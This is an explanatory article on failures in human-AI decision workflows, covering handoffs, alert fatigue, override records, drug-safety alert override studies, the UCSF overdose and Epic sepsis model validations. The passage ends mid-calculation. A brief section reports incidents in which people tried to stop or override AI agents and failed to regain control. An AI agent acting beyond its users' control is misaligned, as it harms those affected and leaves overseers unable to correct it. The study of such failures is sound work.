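# How human-AI decision workflows fail: handoffs, alert fatigue, missing exception paths and undocumented overrides

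## What goes wrong between an adequate model and a real decision

In a human-AI decision workflow, a model produces a score, an alert or a recommendation, and people decide what to do with it. Hospitals use such workflows to catch sepsis early, insurers to decide how much care to pay for, and welfare and child-protection agencies to choose which files to examine more closely. The workflow includes the model, the screen that displays its output, the staff who read the screen, the time they have, the forms they fill in and the rules on who may overrule what. Developers usually test the model by itself. The rest of the workflow often goes untested, and failures in it can harm people even when the model performs exactly as its tests predicted.

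In a hypothetical case, a welfare agency has a model that estimates how likely a claim for housing support is to misstate the claimant's income. The model is decent, since seven in ten of the claims it scores above 80 contain a mistake. A fruit picker files a claim in a month when two employers paid her, one of them late. Her claim is correct but scores 84, which is reasonable because most claims that look like hers are wrong.

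The claim now goes to a reviewer, who has four minutes to decide. He sees the number 84 and a red bar, without the reason for either. The payslip that would settle the matter is in a different system. A notice that the claimant has uploaded a document appears among nine others about postcodes and duplicate phone numbers, and he closes all ten, as he does every time. Even if the double wage bothers him, he can clear the claim only by picking a reason from a menu that doesn't include late wages, and the procedure names nobody he could ask, so he confirms the flag. A colleague clears claims like this one by choosing "other", but the agency stores only the final status, so the people who maintain the model never find out. The agency then writes to tell the claimant that it has stopped her payments because of an irregularity and that she can phone a call centre, whose staff cannot reopen files.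 She falls behind on the rent. If the agency later audits its model against reviewers' decisions, her claim will count as a correct flag.

### Interactional harm and its neighbours

The fruit picker suffered an *interactional harm*, which is harm that arises from how people, procedures and a model work together and that testing the model alone would not reveal. The idea predates the term. Researchers who call AI systems "sociotechnical" hold that harm comes jointly from what a model can do, how people interact with it and where an organisation deploys it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) adopts this view from earlier taxonomies in its study of 1,331 incidents involving children.

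Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, address a narrower problem, the gradual changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that build up over repeated use, mostly of chatbots. A student who talks to an AI companion every day for months may come to depend on it even if every reply would pass a safety test. The benefits reviewer, by contrast, can harm a claimant in one hurried afternoon without having changed at all. The paper's criticism of testing still applies to the reviewer's case, because tests of a model's outputs measure its capabilities but not how people act as a result.

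*Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velázquez, 2025), a research proposal, claims that 69% of real-world AI harms occur in human-AI interaction, while fewer than 10% of safety evaluations address these "interactional harms", which arise once people are using a system. The 69% comes from an earlier study of incident reports by De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues. There is some reason to doubt it, because *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower share. That study sorted 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the US securities regulator by where the harm arose. It put 472 of them, about a quarter, in human interaction, 1,107 in the system's capabilities and 315 in its wider effects on society. The two studies used different collections of incidents and different sorting rules. A crash in which an inattentive driver trusted a flawed driving system,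 for example, could plausibly be classed under human interaction or the system's capabilities.

A third count is higher than the other two. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, trace 83% of workplace incidents to a mismatch between the traits workers wanted in a system and the traits it had, such as a basic system where the task called for a precise one. But they used a language model to estimate, from news reports, whether each incident would still have happened if the system had had the opposite trait. The true share is unknown, though it is probably not small.

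A model error, by contrast, is an output that is wrong about the case at hand. Testing the model on enough cases with known answers shows how often this happens. Every useful model makes some errors, and the flag on the fruit picker's claim was one of the three in ten that the agency should have expected to be wrong. The error led to unpaid rent because nobody later in the process could catch it.

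Biased data misrepresent some group, so a model trained on them makes systematic errors in that group's scores. Testing can also reveal these errors if someone breaks the results down by group. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish deliberate misuse, in which users intend to hurt somebody, from unintentional harm, such as when a manager trusts a biased model and makes a discriminatory hiring decision. The categories overlap in the manager's case because bad data and misplaced trust both contributed.

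One way to sort a mixed case is to imagine changing one thing at a time. If giving the reviewer the payslip would have prevented the harm, even with the same model, the workflow was part of the cause. If a better model in the same workflow would also have prevented it, the model was part of the cause too. Often both are true. The distinction matters because vendors benefit from saying that the model was fine and the staff used it badly. A *technically adequate model* is one that meets a stated performance standard when tested on its own, and anyone who calls a model adequate should state that standard. Harm that occurs when a model is used is not always harm that the model added. Finding out whether the model added it requires the *unassisted baseline*, which is how well people do the same task without the AI.

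### Handoffs, alerts, exceptions and overrides

In a *handoff*, a task or decision passes from machine to person, or back, with whatever information and time go with it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recalls older uses of the word in air traffic control, where one centre hands an aircraft to another, and in medicine, where one doctor hands responsibilities to the next. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) lists what a good handoff requires when software passes a conversation to a human agent. The system should start the handoff before a frustrated user has to ask, and give the reason for it. It should also pass on a complete, readable summary, including everything the software has already tried, whereas the benefits agency passed on only a number and a colour.

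People can have the information they need and still lack the time to act on it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with some autonomy. In 60 of them, somebody could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 42, somebody tried to stop the agent, override it or bring in a human, but failed to regain control. They conclude that how an organisation deploys a model shapes the failure more often than the model's competence does. That is plausible, but their collection cannot show that interactions fail more often than models, because they kept only incidents in which the failure arose between the agent and people.

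*Alert fatigue* is the decline in people's response to alerts as alerts become more numerous, more repetitive or more often irrelevant. Some authors define it as a state of mind. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients*, for example, defines it as the result of alerts taking up so much time and mental energy that clinicians ignore relevant and irrelevant ones alike. The behavioural definition has the advantage that a hospital can check it against its logs. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* combines the two, describing alert fatigue as rising override rates with an underlying shift from deliberate to habitual thinking. The review describes a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer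 than 10. That evidence is partly self-reported and comes from a single point in time, so it cannot establish what caused what.

Alert fatigue depends on timing as well as volume. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* complained of alerts that arrive at the wrong moment, such as a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation status just as a clinician opens the chart to look up something else. Some reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on alerts at all.

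An *exception path* is a defined route by which a case the model handles badly can reach someone with the power to decide it differently. Unusual cases need one because a model applies the same learned pattern to everybody, while much of the value of caseworkers and judges is that they can respond to circumstances nobody foresaw. Many organisations offer only an appeal. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects that a right to human review after the fact puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. Many of them lack the means or knowledge to use it, and the remedy can be slow. The fruit picker might have won an appeal, but her landlord would not have waited for the result.

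An *override* is a person's decision to act against a model's output or dismiss its alert. Overrides can be right or wrong, so they are not a safety feature in themselves. Green reviews considerable evidence that people are poor judges of when to depart from an algorithm's advice, and that their departures often make decisions worse. An organisation can find out whether its own overrides help only if it keeps an *override record* of who overrode what, when and why, which someone can link to the outcome. Without that record, the agency cannot tell whether the colleague who clicks "other" is helping honest claimants or approving bad claims.

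In *Deciding with the machine*, an editorial on nursing, Limongi (2026) wants hospitals to treat a nurse's disagreement with a score as data that feeds back into the system, but warns that requiring a written justification each time makes it easier to agree with the machine than to disagree. Limongi proposes letting the nurse log the disagreement with a single click. That click would record who disagreed and when, but very little about why.

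### Too little response and too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert (an omission error). Green cites a field example in which London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

Better models may make this worse. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, so clinicians are even less able to notice when the system fails. The total number of errors can still fall, but the remaining errors are the ones people are least ready for, which is a problem for anyone relying on human review to catch a good model's mistakes.

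Alert fatigue leads people to respond too little to a system, while automation bias leads them to respond too much. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) treats under-reliance and over-reliance as the two extremes of trust miscalibration, a mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Both can occur on the same ward. Limongi describes an experienced nurse who reflexively dismisses the night's third sepsis alert after weeks of false ones, and a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has flagged nothing. These are illustrations rather than data, but they show a problem for managers, because a hospital that cuts the number of alerts to relieve the first nurse also makes the absence of an alert more reassuring to the second.

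Reviewers can also fail for reasons that have little to do with their psychology. A *thin oversight role* is a reviewing role that exists on paper but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change outcomes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions for a person to oversee a system effectively, and all four must hold:

- causal power, the ability to change what happens;
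- epistemic access, roughly a sufficient grasp of the situation;
- self-control, without which nobody can act on purpose;
- fitting intentions, including the willingness to make the effort.

The benefits reviewer had the last two and little of the others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, adds that intervening must also be feasible, given how often the person has to do it and how much effort it takes each time. For example, a reviewer may have the authority to reopen any file but not the hour needed to do so.

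*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person placed at every decision provides no meaningful oversight if they rubber-stamp each output, and that a supervisor who doesn't routinely approve outputs but can actually monitor the system and intervene may do better. The effectiveness of laws that require human oversight therefore depends heavily on what they require the overseer to do.

### How often an alert is right

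An override rate alone cannot distinguish these failures from good judgement. If staff dismiss nine alerts in ten, they may be tired, or nine alerts in ten may be false. To tell which, we need to know how often the alerts are right, and the figures that developers tend to report do not show this directly.

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases for which the model raises an alert. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. *Prevalence* is the share of true cases among everyone the model screens. A nurse looking at an alert wants to know something else, namely how likely this one is to be correct. That is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct:

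PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of screened people who are cases and trigger an alert. The denominator adds the share who are not cases but trigger one anyway, so it covers all alerts. When the condition is rare, non-cases vastly outnumber cases, so even a small false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) can produce more false alerts than true ones. PPV approaches zero as prevalence does, unless specificity is perfect.

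The same relation is easier to remember in odds. The odds that an alert is correct equal the odds of the condition beforehand multiplied by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). That ratio describes the model at its chosen alert threshold, while the odds beforehand depend on the patient population. A hospital can therefore buy a model with accurate test results, use it on a healthier population, and find that most of its alerts are false, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same (they often don't). Each false alert is a model error, but the hospital chooses whether every alert interrupts a nurse.

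Positive predictive value (PPV) leaves out the cases the model misses, which are where omission errors happen. It also doesn't measure whether a correct alert is useful, and one may be useless if the nurse has already called the doctor.

### Five questions for each case

The claim that the model was adequate and the interaction failed needs testing case by case. Five questions do most of the work.

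1. How good was the model alone? The answer needs a named measure, preferably from the place of use, and an unassisted baseline to set beside it. The baseline can be unflattering: AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes nurses who judged patients far worse with misleading predictions than with none. If the model was simply poor, talk of workflow is a distraction.

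2. What did the person see? Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, point out that audits commonly vary a model's inputs and observe its outputs, and so skip the interface through which most people meet it. Yet the way a screen presents an explanation can lead people to trust a biased prediction.

3. What could the person change? Formal permission to override is a start. It counts for little if using it takes longer than the job allows, or if the form has no box for the true reason.

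4. What did anyone record? A log of final decisions will not do, because it hides both the reviewer who disagreed and gave in and the one who disagreed and was right.

5. Who bore the cost? Wang and colleagues observe that the person who delegates a task, the person it harms and the person who must repair the damage are often different people, and that the one harmed often had no access to the system at all. Blame can travel separately from all of them. Green argues that oversight rules shift it from the agency leaders who designed the arrangement to the frontline staff who operate it, which in the invented case would mean the man with four minutes and a menu.

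## Drug-safety alerts that prescribers override

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a drug database. It shows a warning if it finds a known allergy, a harmful interaction with another drug, a dose above some limit, or kidneys too weak to clear the drug. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, describe the allergy warnings at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. The warning halts the order until the prescriber accepts it or overrides it and picks a reason from a menu. It appears when the drug is on the patient's allergy list or belongs to the same class as a drug on the list. For example, prescribing codeine to a patient with a recorded morphine allergy triggers the warning.

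Most drug-safety alerts follow fixed rules and involve no machine learning. Much of what researchers know about alert fatigue still comes from them, according to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US federal health agency. One reason is the quantity of data. Some $30 billion in federal incentives helped American hospitals buy ordering systems in large numbers, and these systems log each alert and the response to it. Another reason is that the rules are written down, so a reviewer with the patient's chart can work out why an alert fired and whether the prescriber was right to ignore it. This is harder with a score from a predictive model.

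A rule that fires whenever its condition holds is technically adequate only in a narrow sense. A codeine warning can match the allergy list and still be useless to a doctor who knows that the patient took codeine last week.

### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013 the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy about 38 tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one. Robert Wachter, who ran UCSF's division of hospital medicine, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*. Retellings differ in some details.

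The intended dose was 160 mg, or one tablet. According to *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015), a pharmacist asked the resident who had ordered the drug to correct her entry to that amount. She typed 160, but the system was set to keep the unit from the previous entry, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so it treated her correction as 160 mg for every kilogram. EyeWorld attributes the error to the pharmacist and describes milligrams per kilogram as the default for children, which would also have made 160 the wrong dose.

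The unit explains the size of the overdose. If a tablet holds 160 mg, 160 mg per kilogram is one tablet per kilogram, so the 38½ tablets in Salber's account imply that the boy weighed about 38½ kilograms. The 39 tablets in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) look like the same figure rounded up.

The software warned the resident that the dose was much too high. She overrode the warning, probably because most of the alerts she had seen before were unnecessary, according to ALiEM's *Book Club*, an emergency-medicine site's discussion of the book. PSNet adds that colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts". Staff on the ward were therefore teaching newcomers to ignore alerts, which was decent advice on most days.

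The order then passed the pharmacist's check, and a robot processed it. A pharmacist might have balked at counting out the tablets. The World's *When technology goes wrong* (2016) reports that the nurse thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the scan confirmed the number. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. Salber mentions that she was a float nurse on an unfamiliar ward, and that the boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills. He swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

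The barcode scan could confirm only that the tablets matched the order, not that the order was right. The nurse took the scan as a second opinion on the order, a clear case of automation bias. The resident had made the opposite mistake by dismissing a correct warning. The nurse's only exception path was to ask a colleague, who had no time to help.

The technology contributed to the overdose. The dose alert worked, but a different unit default would have prevented the overdose with the same staff and the same alerts. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) reports that the hospital's own investigation found numerous faults in the system. In PSNet's interview *New Insights on Safety and Health IT*, Wachter argues that an error should count as harm from technology even when someone ignored the alert, if that person had 57 other alerts that day. Most classifications would not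 count it that way. He cites a study that attributed 6% of about 100,000 reported medication errors to technology, and thinks the true share is probably higher.

CRICO's *10-fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a case report from a malpractice insurer, describes another dosing case, which ended in the patient's death. Her home medication list gave a dose of the heart drug digoxin without a unit, and she moved to a rehabilitation facility with an order ten times too large. The resident there converted the order correctly from milligrams to micrograms, which preserved the error. The pharmacist received a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum and overrode it. Hospital policy required a call to the prescriber in such a case, but the pharmacist didn't use this exception path.

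### How often prescribers override

Writers on alert fatigue often say that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. The range comes from *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), which reviewed 17 papers, so all the data behind it are at least two decades old. Because the studies covered different alerts in different places, the range is of little use for estimating the override rate at a typical hospital. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) still quoted it in the present tense eleven years later.

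Newer studies are nearly as scattered. Karen Nanji and colleagues published two of the best known. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* summarises the first, on outpatient practices around Boston, and Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden* covers the second, on a large teaching hospital. Two other studies each focus on one kind of alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug interaction alerts, and a study by Slight and colleagues, described in PSNet's *A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts* (2019), covers allergy alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, from Saudi Arabia, has the largest count.

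| Setting | Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston-area outpatients, published 2014 | 157,000, several types | 52% | 53% | Fierce Healthcare |
| Primary care, two Harvard hospitals, 2009–11 | 24,849, interactions | 60% | 68% of 496 reviewed | *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* |
| New York community clinics, 2010–13 | 326,203, interactions and allergies | over 99% | not judged | Ancker and colleagues |
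| 793-bed US teaching hospital, three years | several types | 73% | about 60% | Becker's Hospital Review |
| Inpatients in one US health system, published 2016 | allergies | 81% | over 96% | PSNet |
| Saudi Arabia, 2015–17 | 4.4 million, all types | 95% | small sample only | *Retrospective descriptive assessment* |
| Alabama teaching hospital, 2023 | 101,492, allergies | 98.9% | not judged | Masud and colleagues |

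The rows in the table differ too much in what they count to show whether override rates have risen. Better evidence of a rise comes from two US hospitals that counted the same thing throughout. Pharmaceutical Press cites a study of more than 611,000 allergy alerts at these hospitals, where the override rate climbed to about 88% over ten years.

### When overriding is the right decision

The fourth column matters more than the third. In Nanji's teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73% of alerts and reviewers judged about 40% of those overrides to be wrong, so roughly 29 of every 100 alerts ended in a bad override. For the inpatient allergy alerts in Slight's study the override rate was higher, at 81%, but fewer than 4% of overrides were wrong, which comes to about 3 in 100. The staff who ignored more alerts made far fewer mistakes in doing so. (Both sums assume that the overrides the reviewers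 examined were typical of the rest.)

An average can also obscure a small, dangerous category. In the teaching hospital, only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate when the alert proposed a different drug because of the patient's kidney function, while nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate. The outpatient study found a similar split, from 12% for kidney alerts to 92% for allergy alerts, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. PSNet cautions that the teaching hospital used an old, home-built system, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial ones. The 68% for interaction alerts may not be typical either, because the researchers drew their sample from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, who may judge alerts better or worse than others do.

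Inappropriate overrides do not always harm patients. Masud and colleagues cite earlier work linking them to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs, but PSNet's primer notes that few studies have measured how much harm alert fatigue causes. The argument that alert fatigue is dangerous relies heavily on incidents like the one at UCSF.

A high override rate does not show alert fatigue, since staff may be rightly dismissing false alerts. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that the field mostly does not distinguish fatigue from justified overrides. Ten reviews reported override rates, and three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. One offered a working measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts.

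Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. They also suggest a rougher measure, which is to compare override rates across types of alert. Similar rates may mean that clinicians have stopped reading the alerts, while differing rates probably mean that they are still making judgements, good or bad.

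The Alabama hospital looks worrying by that measure, because its prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that the prescribers may be overriding by reflex. But the alerts may instead have been uniformly useless. About 90% of them fired for a drug other than the one on the allergy list, and in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. Nobody judged the individual overrides, so the data fit both explanations.

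### Overload or desensitisation

Researchers have proposed two mechanisms for alert fatigue. *Overload* means that clinicians get more information, including useless alerts, than they have the time or attention to sort. *Desensitisation* means that an alert works best when it is new and loses its effect with repeated exposure. Reducing useless alerts and simplifying work would address overload, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look would address desensitisation. PSNet's primer assumes the second mechanism by defining alert fatigue as desensitisation.

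Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas using records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians at a network of clinics in and around New York City. The records included the drug alerts in the table and nearly 1.3 million clinical reminders, such as a prompt that a flu vaccine is due. They checked whether clinicians who had more work, more complicated work or more repeated alerts accepted a smaller share.

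Clinicians' workload, measured in either patients or visits, made no visible difference to how often they accepted reminders. But with each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept one, and each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient was associated with a 10% drop in acceptance. These are relative changes, so a 30% fall from the typical acceptance rate of about 19% leaves about 14%.

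Both figures describe reminders, although people often quote them in discussions of drug alerts. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance had almost no room to fall, and its association with repeats was not statistically significant after adjustment. The analysis compared clinicians' averages, so it cannot show that the same doctor accepts fewer reminders on days with more of them. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit even accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured trait of the patients, such as being on many drugs, explains this.

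Their test of desensitisation was much smaller, following six newly introduced reminders, none of them a drug alert, among 46 clinicians. Response peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for people over 65, and the likelier explanation is that patients had got the vaccine elsewhere. The researchers found no support for desensitisation, but this is weak evidence that it does not occur, and they cite a contrary study in which response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their test also could not detect desensitisation that was already present. A clinician who already receives over 4,000 reminders a year may be numb to pop-ups in general, in which case response to a new one would start low and stay low.

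Ancker and colleagues mention a third possible mechanism, probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as responding is useful. On this account, clinicians override alerts because they have correctly learned that most are wrong, not because they are overloaded or desensitized. The figures on repeated alerts fit this explanation reasonably well. If a clinician overrode a drug alert the first time it appeared for a patient, the chance of overriding it the next time was 99.9%. The clinician might have been acting by reflex or might have chosen not to reconsider an earlier decision. The logs record clicks but not the reasoning behind them, so *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* goes too far in crediting the study with evidence that clinicians shifted from analytical to heuristic decision-making.

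### What prescribers enter as a reason

An override menu can fail to record why prescribers override alerts. At the Alabama hospital, 42.8% of the reasons selected were "Interaction noted, will take precautions", 29.1% were "Chart Review: No action" and 14.8% were "Essential therapy, will take precautions". Prescribers marked the allergy information as incorrect in 0.4% of cases. Yet 70% of the alerts concerned a drug that the patient had received before, often after the allergy was on file. The nine reasons that Masud and colleagues list do not include the patient having tolerated the drug, so a prescriber with that good reason had to choose a different one.

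Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they anticipate the false alarms and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is easy to believe given the numbers. A study that judges overrides by the reasons entered may therefore be assessing the menu options rather than the physicians' actual reasons. Even when a physician selects "Will take precautions", nothing in the field shows whether anyone took them.

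Many prescribers give no real reason for overriding an alert. The Saudi study found none for 37.7% of overrides. A 2007 study by Grizzle and colleagues, summarised in PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011), found that 53% of prescribers offered no clinical justification, although more than 70% of the overrides concerned critical interactions. A pharmacist who later reviews such an order has to guess the reason or telephone the prescriber, and the hospital cannot learn from its overrides without knowing why they were made.

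Requiring prescribers to respond to an alert does not obviously make it more effective. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010) compared two alerts about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with anti-inflammatory painkillers. The 1,963 clinicians were assigned either an alert they had to respond to before continuing or a standard passive message. The alert that required a response was no better than the passive one at stopping clinicians from prescribing the combination.

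Making prescribers retype an unusual dose might catch slips. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a children's prescribing system that requires this when a dose falls outside the permitted range. Its designers chose retyping over asking for a reason because a doctor can have a good reason for an unusual dose and still mistype it. This is sensible for a stray zero, but it would probably have failed at UCSF, because the resident's number was correct and she would have typed 160 again. To catch her error, the screen would have had to make her enter the total, over 6,000 mg, or the number of tablets.

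### Removing alerts and filtering them

*Tiering* sorts alerts by severity and lets only the serious ones interrupt. PSNet's primer recommends it, along with tailoring alerts to the patient, so that a warning about a drug that damages kidneys appears only for people whose kidneys are at risk. A programme in the US veterans' health system that applied these principles and trained its doctors slightly reduced the number of alerts, but this result does not show whether patients were safer. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* (published in July 2026, though its literature search ended in March 2024) describes a multicentre study in which tailored kidney alerts led to fewer inappropriate overrides than standard ones. The studies it found of AI-based tools were mostly at single sites, and it recommends trials across several hospitals that count injuries from drugs.

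Hospitals can also remove alerts altogether. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Fewer interruptions are worth having, but the lower rate does not prove that pharmacists read the remaining alerts more carefully. If pharmacists accept 7 alerts in 100 and the hospital removes 50 of those they override, they will accept 7 in 50, and the override rate will fall to 86% even though their decisions haven't changed.

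Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic from January to June 2023, excluding drug-interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven of the alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. The worst was a warning that nobody had verified a patient's home medications, which staff overrode 99% of the time. It fired whenever a physician opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it, so the warning was accurate but the doctor could only wait. The clinic kept several others to satisfy regulators.

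Another alert, for patients in the wrong kind of infection isolation, began firing much more often in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the software. The hospital, however, had just ended universal masking for COVID-19. The study describes a method for finding such alerts and does not claim that patients were safer afterwards.

Deciding which alerts to switch off is harder than finding which ones prescribers override. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found it risky to switch off interaction alerts across a whole hospital, because departments differ in what their doctors know and how closely they monitor patients. A warning that cardiologists already know about may be new to surgeons. PSNet also cites the fear of lawsuits, since a vendor that removes an alert may have to explain its absence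 after an injury. Patient outcomes are a safer guide than override rates. In one project that PSNet describes, researchers traced antibiotic overdoses back through the prescribing alerts and used the findings to refine the system and remove some useless warnings.

Filtering works patient by patient. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient had already received the drug. They have not tested this, and the study presumes that patients tolerated the earlier doses when the hospital knows only that it gave them. Many of those doses must have followed an overridden alert. If prescribers overrode those alerts without thinking, the filter would hide later warnings because of decisions nobody had examined. The lower figure is somewhat safer because it counts only doses given after the allergy was on file, but if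 a patient reacted to such a dose and nobody updated the list, the filter would still hide the alert.

A machine-learning filter could make this worse if it learns from clinicians' behaviour. Kidney alerts were among those that prescribers in the Boston outpatient study were most likely to override, and only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. A model trained to hide the alerts that doctors dismiss would predict these dismissals accurately, and so score well on its own test, while hiding warnings that doctors were wrong to ignore. Training the filter on reviewers' judgements would avoid this problem, but those judgements take expert time, and the studies in the table have them for only a fraction of their alerts. A hospital could start by running the filter with every alert still on screen and asking reviewers to check those it would have hidden.

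## Hospital alerts for sepsis and kidney injury

Unlike a drug-safety alert, which appears when a doctor places an order, a sepsis alert can appear without any action by staff, because a model has recalculated a patient's risk and the result exceeds a threshold. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, but the early signs, such as fever or a fast pulse, have many other causes.

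The Epic Sepsis Model is among the most widely used sepsis alert tools and comes with Epic Systems' electronic health record software. Every 15 minutes it calculates a score between 0 and 100 for each patient from data such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medications. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and the software shows an alert when a patient's score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms. A patient who stays three days gets nearly 300 scores, any of which can trigger a false alert.

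Researchers usually judge such a model by its *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because the AUC measures only the ranking and does not account for how rare sepsis is, a nurse cannot tell from it how likely an alert is to be right.

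### The first Epic model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled several such tests and found an AUC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

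Part of the gap came from differing definitions of sepsis. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the Michigan researchers, who did not think Epic's analysis was wrong but objected to its use of billing codes to define sepsis.

The first version also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order may add nothing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, the alert came after onset half the time, and the median warning was zero minutes. The software displayed the alert only when someone opened the patient's chart, which may account for some of the delay. Still, the model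 was weak, with an AUC near 0.65, and a better workflow would not have changed that. The University of Michigan had already paused its alerts in April 2020 because nurses reported getting too many.

### Version 2 at Tufts

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of algorithm, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were running it by August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version.

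In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalizations, including emergency visits, at the three Boston-area hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system. The model ran in the background without showing clinicians its scores, so the scores could not affect care. They used the general version without retraining it, and a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 hospitalizations, or 3.3%.

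They first judged the model in the usual way, once per hospitalization. For patients who developed sepsis they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, which is very good. At the threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%. The positive predictive value (PPV) follows from these figures:

- Of the 1,049 hospitalizations with sepsis, 62% had an alert, which makes 650 true alerts.
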